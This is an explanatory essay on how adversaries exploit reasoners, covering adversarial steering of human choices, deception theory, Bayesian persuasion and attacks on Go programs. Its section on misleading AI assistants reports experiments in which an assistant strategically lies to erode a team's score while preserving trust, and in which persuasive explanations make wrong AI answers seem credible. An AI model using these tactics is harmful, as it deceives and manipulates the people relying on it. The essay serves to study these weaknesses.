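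Tian and colleagues tested a modern program on 30 volunteers. Each played 150 rounds of guessing whether the program had hidden a treasure on the left or the right. The program models people by how many steps ahead they think. The simplest player expects the program to repeat its last choice, so she picks the side where the treasure just was. A player who thinks one step further reasons that the program will predict that she'll repeat her own last choice and will hide the treasure on the other side, so she switches. The program estimates how a person's depth of reasoning changes after wins and losses, and hides the treasure on the side it predicts she won't pick. At least 5% of the time, it goes against its best prediction to make its method harder to work out.

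The modelling program beat 27 of the 30 volunteers. The same volunteers also played 150 rounds against a program that hid the treasure at random, and that program's average score stayed close to zero. The modelling program gained points almost as fast against the volunteers as against simulated players who behaved exactly as its model assumed.

### Steering people towards a target

In matching pennies, the adversary only needs to predict a person's choices, but many adversaries also want to change them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for this and tested it in three experiments. They first trained a neural network to imitate people by predicting each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. A second program, the adversary, then practised on this network, because practising on people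 would have taken far too long. It learned by trial and error which rewards or events push the network towards a target. Finally, they tested the adversary on people whose choices had not been used to train the network.

In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. After each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, and people always received the reward assigned to the square they chose. The adversary tried to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

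The network learned from the choices of 484 people in an earlier study. The adversary then played 157 new people, who chose the target square on 70% of rounds on average. Since both squares carried the same number of rewards, one might have expected about 50%.

The adversary succeeded by controlling which rewards people saw. People saw the result only for the square they chose, so a reward on the unchosen square had no effect on them. The adversary put rewards on the target when the network predicted that the person would choose it. It used up the non-target square's 25 rewards when the network predicted that the person was unlikely to choose that square.

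Simulated games against the network show more of the adversary's tactics:

- It began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the network had settled there, it paid only some of the time, which kept the preference alive and saved rewards for later.
- When the network tried the other square, the adversary briefly paid more often on the target to bring it back.
- In one game the network tended to return to the target after a single unrewarded try of the other square. The adversary waited for each such try and put a reward on the other square in the next round, just as the network was leaving it.

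Every face that people saw was accurate, and the adversary gave them no false information about the squares. The 70% figure also doesn't show that they lost money. A person who always chose the same square would have earned 25 cents whichever square it was, so preferring the target was not in itself a mistake. The experiment shows that an adversary can strongly influence people's choices, but not how much it could take from them this way.

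The adversary's success depended on having the right model. Dezfouli and colleagues also prepared an adversary for Q-learning, a simple learning program that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. They then swapped the opponents. The table shows how often each adversary's opponent chose the target:

| Adversary prepared for | Against Q-learning | Against the network that imitates people |
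|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Without the adversary's influence, the figure would be about 50%. Each adversary was therefore far less effective against a learner it hadn't prepared for, even though the task and rules were the same.

The second experiment tested whether an adversary could cause plain mistakes. People saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for the common shape, which appeared 90% of the time, and not press it for the rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It chose the order without seeing the person's responses, so it relied on how people behave in general. The network had learned from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order.

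The 139 new people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People become more likely to press wrongly as the task goes on, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It didn't put them all there, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The effect is modest, but the adversary could change only the order of the shapes.

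The third experiment was a ten-round trust game, in which too much caution also costs money. In each round a person receives 20 units, worth a cent each, and can invest any part of them with a partner. The experimenters triple the investment, and the partner chooses how much of the tripled sum to return. A person who never invests is sure to finish with 200 units. If the person invests everything in every round and the partner always returns half, each gets 30 units a round and finishes with 300.

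The adversary took the partner's role. The network had been trained on the choices of 232 people whose partner made repayments at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as it could and another to make the two players' totals as equal as possible. The first, tested on 209 people, earned more than the random partner did. The second, tested on 155, left a smaller gap between the two players than the random partner did.

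The selfish adversary made high repayments at first, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If a person invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. The fair adversary also began with high repayments when investments were small, because the two players' earnings in a round can be equal only if the person invests at least 5 units. Later it made repayments proportional to investments. When somebody invested 10 units, for example, it returned about 30% of the tripled sum, which left each player with roughly 20.

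People could not reliably tell from early generosity whether their partner was fair or selfish. Either partner's repayments could fall later, so a person who stopped investing at the first drop might have abandoned a fair partner.

The adversaries did somewhat worse against people than against the networks that imitated them. In the first experiment, people chose the target 70% of the time and the network chose it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those who supplied the training data. More generally, they point out that the network learns from people in ordinary conditions, so its predictions may fail when the adversary pushes people into situations that rarely arise otherwise. An adversary that acts on an imperfect model could therefore make the model less accurate.

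Participants also had little reason to spend effort looking for a hidden pattern, because they received only 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiling face or unit earned. The adversary controlled every reward or every shape that a person saw. A swindler rarely has such control, because the victim can also consult friends, compare other offers or walk away. In a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The experiments show that the method works on people, but they used much simpler tasks than the ones in which anybody would want to apply it, so they support "theoretical" better than "staggering".

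### AI assistants that mislead

Later experiments gave the adversary less control over the task and a more familiar role. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three university students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and then divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to those with the right answer, so it did best by working out whom to trust. The students learned the correct answer after every round.

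For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and gave the right answer 75% of the time. After that it tried to lower the team's score while keeping enough trust for its lies to influence the team. When it lied, it sided with the student who had been most accurate so far, if that student was wrong in that round. Its wrong answer then had the support of the person the team had most reason to believe. To simplify its calculations, the researchers had it answer correctly whenever all three students were right and wrongly whenever all three were wrong.

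The assistant decided when to lie by using a model of how the team's trust would change. For thirteen teams, the model was a neural network trained on data from earlier teams. For the other twelve, it was a simpler psychological model in which trust rises with each correct answer and falls with each wrong one. The neural network predicted the students' allocation of points more accurately, and scores fell more when the assistant used it. Those teams scored significantly lower than they had in the first ten rounds. With the simpler model, the fall was small enough that chance alone would produce one like it about 12% of the time.

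The students did become suspicious and gave the assistant's answers fewer and fewer points, but Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this happened only after the assistant had done significant harm. The students also failed to learn which teammates were the most and least accurate. The assistant may have contributed by backing the best player's mistakes, although the students' abilities may have been too similar to tell apart.

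No team had an assistant that simply became less accurate, which would also have lowered scores, so the study cannot separate the effect of well-timed lies from the effect of more wrong answers. The difference between the two attacks suggests that the quality of the model mattered, but it comes from only 25 teams. The method also needs a reliable record of who was right in each round, which is available in a trivia game but not for most real decisions.

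Musaffar and colleagues replayed the same games to four language models, which had to allocate the points using the record of past answers and the students' conversation. The attacks lowered all four scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the students overall, but it and o3-mini, another model that reasons step by step, lost the most to the attacks, mainly because those two had scored so well without them.

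An adversary may also mislead people without keeping any record of their behaviour. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested an attack that changes only the explanation given with an AI system's wrong answer. They asked more than 200 people to make decisions with AI help, and varied the explanations' type of reasoning, type of evidence, tone, and visual presentation. They then compared how much people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations and right answers with ordinary ones.

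People reported almost the same trust in both. The most effective explanations read like a competent expert's, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone, and reasoning suited to the subject. People were most vulnerable on harder questions and in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business. They were less vulnerable in mathematics and law, where they could follow the logic. Younger people, those with less formal education, and those who already trusted AI were misled more often. Older and highly educated participants relied more on what they already knew.

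In terms of signal detection theory, these people had very little discrimination. If explanations of right and wrong answers seem equally trustworthy to someone, doubting all explanations more will reduce their trust in the right answers about as much as in the wrong ones. The people who did better could check the explanation against their own knowledge.

Fan and colleagues also followed trust over a series of tasks. It depended mainly on the current explanation, with little carried over from earlier tasks. Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly detected misleading explanations, but a run of honest ones restored it. This forgiveness makes people less likely to wrongly reject explanations after an isolated error. It also lets an adversary who has been caught regain trust by behaving well for a while, much as the selfish partner in the trust game began by being generous.

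### Exploiting players stronger than any human

The board game Go provides a hard test of whether these weaknesses disappear in a reasoner that is good enough at its task, because the best programs play far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs.

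The best-known attack on the Go program KataGo leads it to build a group of stones that closes into a loop, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo misjudges this type of position, and the adversary steers the game towards it. The attack works even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions before each move, so limited search does not explain the weakness. Such positions are rare in ordinary games, which is why KataGo could have the weakness and still beat other opponents.

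One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs. He did not need to be the better player in general, because he could choose the kind of position that would decide the game. A seller has the same advantage when he offers a buyer only the goods that the buyer overpays for.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained an existing adversary further against the improved version from December 2023. The adversary won 65% of games, with KataGo examining about 4,000 positions per move. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo makes a move that gives away two stones.

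In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attacks. The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 version. This adversary also used a loop, but a larger and more elongated one than in the original attack, and it won 56% of games even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move.

With the defence, the adversary won less often than it had against the original KataGo, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that the extra training made attacks harder to find and may have reduced their variety. But KataGo had learned to handle the loops it was shown, not loops in general. The researchers attacked after the defence was in place, so they needed to find only one loop that the program still misjudged, while the developer had to protect it against every possible loop.

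## Can a reasoner be misled by true statements alone?

The adversary steered people towards one of two squares by controlling which results they saw, and every result it showed them was true. A speaker can also steer a listener by choosing which true things to say. The listener then receives filtered evidence, which is true information that somebody has selected because it favours a particular conclusion.

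In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to say anything false, but he needn't tell everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. The buyer can't look at the box herself. Since the stamp is real evidence, it seems that she must raise her estimate of the chance that the box holds a diamond, and raise it again for every further sign he mentions. If so, he could make her believe anything, given enough signs to choose from.

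### Updating on what the speaker chose to say

The standard remedy is for the listener to update on the fact that this speaker told her X, not just on X itself. She asks how likely he was to say X if the box holds a diamond, and how likely if it is empty. If he would find something to praise in any box, she learns little from his praise.

A coin example from the same essay makes the difference easy to calculate. The coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as likely if the coin favours heads. A listener who updates on the three heads alone therefore arrives at odds of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or 89%, that it does. If she also considers how the speaker chose what to report, she may get a very different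 answer:

| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|
| He settled on flips 4, 6 and 9 before seeing any results | 89% |
| He names three heads whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| He names every head | 6% |

In the second case, she learns only that at least three of the ten flips came up heads. This happens 99.7% of the time if the coin favours heads, but also 70% of the time if it favours tails. In the third case, she can work out that the other seven flips were tails, which makes the odds 16 to 1 against the coin favouring heads.

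The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, illustrates the same point. One of three rooms holds $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens another door with an empty room behind it, the contestant should switch to door 3, which has a two-thirds chance of hiding the money. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, she should keep door 1. Yudkowsky observes that people go wrong when they update only on the empty room and forget to ask why the host showed it to them.

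### When silence counts against the speaker

A speaker's omissions can matter more than his statements. Suppose he wants the listener to believe that the coin favours heads, so he names the flips that landed heads, one at a time, until he runs out. Her probability that it favours heads should start at 50%, rise to 59% after the third head and reach 81% after the fifth. If he then stops, she knows that the other five flips were tails, and she should return to 50%. Yudkowsky described this pattern in the discussion below his essay. Belief rises while the clever arguer talks, then drops sharply when he reaches his conclusion, because the listener now knows he has nothing more to offer. The drop depends on his choosing to stop, so if the telephone line fails after the fifth head, she should stay at 81%.

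A listener may grow suspicious even before a speaker finishes, since people usually put their best arguments first. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models arguments as numbers drawn from a bell curve whose average the listener is trying to estimate. If she knows the speaker is holding some numbers back, a low number can rationally raise her estimate. So a person who hears a weak objection to her view may be right to hold the view more firmly, if she thinks the objector would have used a better one if one existed. Psychologists call this the backfire effect and usually treat it as a bias.

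A speaker who expects listeners to reason like this has a motive to disclose information. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can report or conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot falsify them, and whose commission grows with the amount the buyer buys. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer's decision, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

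Suppose a product comes in five equally common grades, worth $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500, and every seller can prove their grade at no cost. If nobody did, buyers would pay the average of $300, and sellers of the two best grades would do better by proving theirs. The three remaining grades are worth $200 on average, so sellers of the $300 grade would prove theirs too. That leaves an average of $150, and sellers of the $200 grade would do the same. Only the worst grade is left, so buyers are right to assume that any seller who stays silent has it. Economists call this process unravelling.

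Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". The buyer applies it to vague claims as well. If the salesman says that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she assumes that it just meets it. She never turns away a good product by mistake, because any seller with something better can prove it.

The argument requires the buyer to notice when a seller is concealing something. Milgrom points out that she must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that unravelling breaks down when she is unsure what the seller knows. Suppose half of the sellers in the example don't know their own grade. Those who know that they have one of the two worst grades can now stay silent and pass for ignorant. The silent sellers' products are then worth about $257 on average. Buyers who understand this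 will pay $257 and break even, but the ignorant sellers will lose $43 on average. Buyers who assume that every silent seller is ignorant will pay $300 and lose $43 on average.

A listener with limited attention can't insist on hearing everything. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say three out of ten. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the three most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of these three. She decides with less information than she could have had, but draws the right conclusion from what she hears.

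People are less careful than Milgrom's buyer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average these expectations were accurate. Judging by their actions and stated beliefs, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

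The senders in this game understood the receivers well enough to profit without saying anything false. Jin and colleagues limit their finding to receivers who had no repeated feedback. Many everyday decisions also lack it, since someone who buys a house or chooses a surgeon rarely gets to try again and compare results.

A listener can also be too suspicious of selection. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. A person who cares enough about a question to be annoyed by an argument probably already knows her own side's best arguments, so she learns nothing new when the other side leaves them out. The blue stamp on the box still counts as evidence. She has more reason for caution when the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side.

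Courts deal with one-sidedness by hearing a second biased speaker. Either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court should see all of it. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between. He is less hopeful about questions with many possible answers, where the right one may have no advocate.

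### Influencing a judge who reasons perfectly

A speaker can influence even a listener who knows exactly how the speaker selects the evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows how he designed the investigation.

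With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better than either by choosing an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are as follows:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
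| Incriminating result | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Clearing result | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

When the result is incriminating, guilt and innocence are equally likely. The judge is then indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could get her to convict by incriminating slightly fewer innocent people.) She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

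No rule of reasoning prevents this. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to her belief before it, and they do: she is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and 0% sure in 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor gains by getting her to 50% as often as possible. He loses nothing if she becomes certain of innocence in the other cases, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

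Yet the judge's accuracy hasn't fallen. With no evidence she acquits everybody and is right 70 times in 100. With the prosecutor's evidence she is right about the 30 guilty people and 40 of the innocent, which is again 70. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as the full truth would have given him, and the whole benefit of the investigation. The 30 innocent people in prison have lost a great deal, but this kind of influence is not yet exploitation, because the judge has lost nothing by her own standard.

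A more cautious judge gets better evidence. Suppose she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor's best investigation can then incriminate all 30 guilty defendants but only about 3 of the 70 innocent ones, so about 97 of her 100 verdicts are now right. The stricter threshold helps only because it forces the prosecutor to choose a more informative investigation.

The prosecutor must know how cautious the judge is. If he designs his evidence for a judge who convicts when guilt is 50% likely, a judge who requires 90% will acquit everybody, including the 30 who are guilty. Robertson studied a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor can benefit even if her aversion to such losses is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it.

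The judge does lose if she is wrong about how the prosecutor selects his evidence. Economists reserve the term "Bayesian persuasion" for cases where the listener, as Kamenica (2019) puts it, understands how information is generated. Suppose instead that she can't see how he designed the investigation and assumes that it incriminates only 10% of innocent people. Out of 100 defendants, she would expect it to incriminate all 30 who are guilty and 7 of the 70 who are innocent, so an incriminating result would make her 81% sure of guilt and she would convict. A prosecutor who knows this can choose tests that incriminate everyone. He still reports every result truthfully, but she convicts all 100 defendants and is right about only 30. If she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been right about 70.

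### Can a listener allow for every way of selecting?

A listener who wants to avoid this mistake needs hypotheses about how the speaker chooses what to say. The AI researcher Abram Demski argues that no bounded reasoner can do this perfectly, even if the speaker never lies. He considers a Bayesian listener who hears a series of statements, and he sets four requirements that each seem reasonable:

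- She has a rich set of hypotheses about the speaker. If a computer program could produce a certain list of statements, she gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
- She believes that the speaker is honest, so she is certain that anything he says is true. He may select facts but not invent them.
- Her beliefs are minimally consistent, in that her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 100%. She doesn't have to know all the logical consequences of what she believes.
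- Her beliefs are computable, so some program could work out the probability that she gives to any statement.

According to Demski, she cannot meet all four at once. His example is a speaker who lists the theorems of arithmetic, the statements that follow from a standard set of axioms. A simple program can do this by working through all possible proofs one after another, so the first requirement obliges the listener to take such a speaker seriously. The argument then goes as follows:

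1. After hearing enough theorems, the listener can become more than 50% confident that the speaker is listing all the theorems of arithmetic and nothing else.
2. Such a speaker will get to every theorem eventually. For any theorem, she must therefore think it more than 50% likely that he will state it at some point.
3. Because she believes that everything he says is true, she must already give every theorem a probability above 50%, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.
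4. By minimal consistency, she must give the negation of every theorem a probability below 50%.
5. If her beliefs were computable, a program could therefore tell provable statements from disprovable ones by checking whether her probability is above 50%.

No program can calculate a listener's probabilities so that every provable statement of arithmetic gets more than 50% and every disprovable one gets less. The reason is much the same as why no deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated if it rains exactly when she says it won't. Logicians can write a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "The listener's probability for this statement is 50% or less." Suppose the program calculates that her probability is 70%. The statement is then false, and arithmetic can prove it false by following the program's calculation step by step, so her probability should have been below 50%. If the program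 calculates 30% instead, the statement is true and provable, so her probability should have been above 50%.

Demski only sketches this proof. His conclusion is surprising because the program that produces the speaker's statements is short, and the listener may have a perfect model of him among her hypotheses. She is misled only when she combines a good model of what he will say with complete trust that it is true. The argument doesn't show that anyone could make money from her, and the speaker isn't trying to mislead her.

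One could object to the assumption of perfect honesty, since hardly anybody trusts a speaker completely. Demski replies that the standard treatment of filtered evidence normally assumes that whatever the listener observes is true. Dropping that assumption would be a radical departure. A little doubt doesn't solve the problem either. If the listener is 90% sure that the speaker will eventually state every theorem, and thinks that any statement he makes is at least 90% likely to be true, she must still give every theorem a probability of at least 81%. To avoid this, she would have to distrust some of his statements heavily.

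The example is also purely logical, whereas clever arguers mostly argue about questions such as what a box contains or whether a defendant is guilty. Demski acknowledged that he had no practical case in which the Bayesian method fails, but he sees the same difficulty whenever people rely on something outside their own heads, such as a calculator or a notepad. The seemingly simple belief that the calculator's answers are correct implies a great many things that a reasoner with less computing power than the calculator can't work out, and a bounded Bayesian has no way to represent that belief.

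One commenter attributed the problem to the word "ever" in the honesty assumption, which covers everything the speaker will ever say, and proposed that the listener use incomplete hypotheses, which make predictions about some things and leave the rest open. For instance, she could believe that everything the speaker has said so far or will say in the next 1,000 steps is true, which may be simple enough for her to learn and use. Demski objected that such a listener only appears to believe in the speaker's honesty. She approximates the idea as well as she can, but she can't conceive of a perfectly honest speaker. He would prefer a reasoner that can suspect that a speaker is perfectly honest and then use approximations to reason about that possibility.

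The commenter answered that incomplete hypotheses can express one kind of perfect honesty after all. If the speaker always reveals right answers, the listener can learn to repeat any answer she has already heard, and she can separately learn to predict what the speaker will say next. Only the combination of the two is too hard to compute. Demski was impressed by how much this approach achieved. It seems the most promising solution, because it gives up only conclusions that a bounded listener couldn't have reached.

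Another commenter doubted that the result had much to do with filtered evidence. In his view, Demski had shown only that nobody can know in advance everything that follows from a model of the speaker. Demski answered that a Bayesian can't use this excuse, because a hypothesis has all its implications from the start, whether or not the reasoner has worked them out. This rule doesn't bind a logical inductor, which keeps revising its probabilities as it calculates. But Demski agreed that, as research, the result would be better presented as a limit on a particular way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

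### The case of partisan news

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a 2023 reply to Demski, gives the practical example he lacked. In its example, news sources fall into two camps, each trying to win the reader over. Both camps include reliable sources that report selected facts about the same world, but the reader doesn't know how many or which ones. Once one camp persuades her, she will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. Unlike the buyer with the box, she has to work out whom to trust from the same reports she is trying to judge.

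Suppose a reader is 90% sure that camp A is right, and then reads several independent reports from camp B, each twice as likely to appear if B is right as if A is right. Her odds in favour of A should fall from 9:1 to 9:8 after three reports, and to 9:16 after a fourth, which should change her mind. But if she judges each report by what she believed before reading it, and rejects it because she distrusts the source, she will still be 90% sure of A after a hundred reports.

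The reply argues that even a reader who avoids this mistake faces a calculation she can't do. Her beliefs form a Bayesian network, a web of statements in which the probability of each depends on some of the others. Computer scientists have shown that, unless P = NP, no method can quickly update every such network after a single observation, even if the answer may be off by almost 50 percentage points. One more report may be enough to move the reader from one camp's whole picture of the world to the other's, and she may have no practical way to find out which report should do so. Sources can also make mathematical claims, perhaps in the form of statements about economics, and these raise Demski's problem again.

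Commenters questioned how much of this has to do with partisan news. One said the argument would be uninteresting if it followed from the general difficulty of updating on anything. The reply's author answered that approximate updating is fast when every belief in the network stays well away from 0% and 100%. In his view, the difficulty arises here because the two camps offer mutually exclusive pictures. Another commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof. Their absence is a serious gap, because the theorems show only that some networks are hard to update. The four reports above take a few seconds to work through, and the author hasn't shown that a reader's real beliefs about the news are any closer to the hard cases.

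Others thought readers could avoid the calculation. One advised them not to let either camp persuade them and to assume that both have many flaws. A reader who does this is harder to mislead, but she also discards the accurate reports that each camp is assumed to contain. Another commenter objected that readers can learn how a particular news outlet works and can often check its claims against the text of a proposed law, a court's published ruling or a scientific paper. Some facts also become clearer with time, as they did after *The New York Times*'s misleading coverage at the start of the Iraq war.

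## Why does deception survive when people expect it?

Most speakers can lie, unlike Milgrom's salesman and the prosecutor, who could only choose which facts to report. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. An enemy's hints about where he will attack are cheap talk, and so is a stranger's assurance that a used car runs well.

If speaker and listener have directly opposed interests, a fully rational listener should ignore cheap talk. If a message told her something useful, she would act on it and gain at the speaker's expense, so he would have done better to send a different message. His message therefore carries no information in equilibrium. Yet, as Crawford points out, people deceive their enemies all the time, and it often works.

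### The feint at Calais

In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. They placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would land at Calais. The Germans put too much of their defence at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, built a model of lying around this example. He treats the fake army as roughly cheap talk and admits that the real history was much more complex.

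Calais is closer to England, so an undefended Calais was the better prize. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives the payoffs below, exaggerated to make the difference easy to see. The numbers are the Allies' gains and the Germans' losses.

| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

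If both sides are fully rational, the Allies attack Calais 40% of the time and the Germans defend it 60% of the time. The Allies gain 0.2 on average, and the fake army makes no difference. This doesn't explain why the Germans paid attention to something their enemy could fake so easily. It also doesn't explain why the Allies, if they expected the Germans to believe them, didn't feint at Normandy and attack Calais, the more valuable target.

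Crawford argues that deception survives because some commanders on each side follow simple rules. People who hear a message first take in its literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy. Some receivers stop there and believe it. Others go a step further, expect a lie, and do the opposite of what the message suggests. A simple sender says "Normandy" if he expects the receiver to believe him and "Calais" if he expects the receiver to invert the message. Either way, he attacks Calais because he is sure that his trick will work.

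The remaining commanders are sophisticated. They know how common each type is and choose the best response to the whole mixture, including one another. Suppose that 100 possible Allied commanders divide as follows:

| Allied commanders | Message | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 45 who expect belief | Normandy | Calais |
| 30 who expect inversion | Calais | Calais |
| 25 sophisticated | Calais | Normandy |

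Suppose also that 45 of 100 German commanders believe what they hear, 30 believe the opposite, and 25 are sophisticated. A sophisticated German who hears "Normandy" knows that only simple liars say this, so he defends Calais. If he hears "Calais", the message comes from one of 55 Allied commanders, 30 of whom will attack there. Calais is the more likely target and would be more damaging to lose, so he defends it again and loses to every sophisticated opponent, because they all attack Normandy.

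The sophisticated Allied commander has also chosen well by feinting at Calais and attacking Normandy. This plan beats the 45 believers and the 25 sophisticated Germans and fails against the 30 inverters, for an average gain of 0.40. Feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais would win 2 from each believer but lose 1 to each of the others, for an average of 0.35. The Allies therefore attack Normandy, though it is the lesser prize, because sophisticated Germans always guard Calais.

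In one sense the sophisticated Germans aren't fooled, because they know that 25 of the 55 commanders who say "Calais" are lying. But they can't tell which ones, and their best policy loses to those 25. The sophisticated liars can't be singled out because simple commanders send the same message. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, this protection disappears and they have to randomise. The result is then the same as if nobody had sent a message.

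### Why inverting every message is no safer

Cao Cao was an inverter who took the fires on Huarong Road for a bluff and went that way. If he had taken them at face value, he would have escaped by the main road. But always believing such signs would have been just as dangerous against an enemy who lit fires on one road and waited on the other.

With the D-Day payoffs, a German commander who believes every message loses 2 to an opponent who says "Normandy" and attacks Calais. One who inverts every message also loses 2, to an opponent who truthfully says "Calais". The value of the game to the Germans is −0.2, so both commanders have an exploitability of 1.8. A commander who ignores messages and always defends Calais has an exploitability of 0.8. Only one who ignores messages and defends Calais with a probability of 60% has an exploitability of zero.

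The inverter distrusts his enemy completely, but his actions still depend on the enemy's message. To be safe, he must ignore it. He loses nothing by ignoring an enemy's message, but he may lose useful information if the sender's interests partly match his own.

### When interests partly agree

A stock analyst, for example, wants investors to do well but may also want to please the companies he rates. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what such a speaker can credibly say. In equilibrium he divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. The closer his interests are to the listener's, the more he can tell her. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission*, corrected mistakes in the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

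Suppose that a share is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, and that the analyst wants the investor's estimate to be $10 too high. If she believed his exact figures, he would add $10 to each. Once she learned to subtract it, he would add more. But he can credibly tell her whether the share is worth more or less than $30, and her best estimate is then $65 if he says more and $15 if he says less.

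When the true value is exactly $30, the analyst wants her to think it is $40. This is halfway between her two possible estimates, so he doesn't mind which message he sends, provided that errors in either direction bother him equally. He prefers the lower estimate when the value is below $30 and the higher one when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her estimate to be only $5 too high, he could credibly distinguish three ranges. If he wanted it to be $25 or more too high, nothing he said would be credible.

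The analyst deceives nobody here, since every message is true and the investor's estimates are right on average. But because she mistrusts him, she learns almost none of the detail. He also fails to raise her average estimate, and both would be better off if he could commit to reporting the exact value.

Real analysts have gone further than vagueness. In a case that Crawford retells, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch kept a favourable public rating on an internet company whose shares had fallen from about $23 to $4. According to the regulators' complaint, he was meanwhile disparaging the company in private emails to colleagues. Regulators later fined him millions of dollars and banned him from the industry for life.

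Wang, Spezio and Camerer turned this case into a laboratory game, whose results Crawford reports. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message from 1 to 5. A receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5 and did best by matching the true number. The sender wanted the action to be 0, 1 or 2 above the true number, depending on the version of the game.

With identical interests, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as theory predicts. With a gap of 2, theory predicts that messages carry no information and receivers always choose 3. Senders did exaggerate, but they still tended to send higher messages when the true number was higher. Receivers trusted the messages too much, choosing higher actions than was justified even given how truthful these senders were. Less information got across as the gap widened, as Sobel and Crawford's theory suggests.

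Simple rules of the D-Day kind fit these results well. A sender who expects to be believed adds the gap to the true number, and a sender who expects the receiver to subtract the gap adds it twice. Because this reasoning starts from the literal truth and stops after a few steps, some honesty and some trust survive. A dislike of lying could also explain why senders were more truthful than predicted, but not why receivers trusted them more than the senders' behaviour justified.

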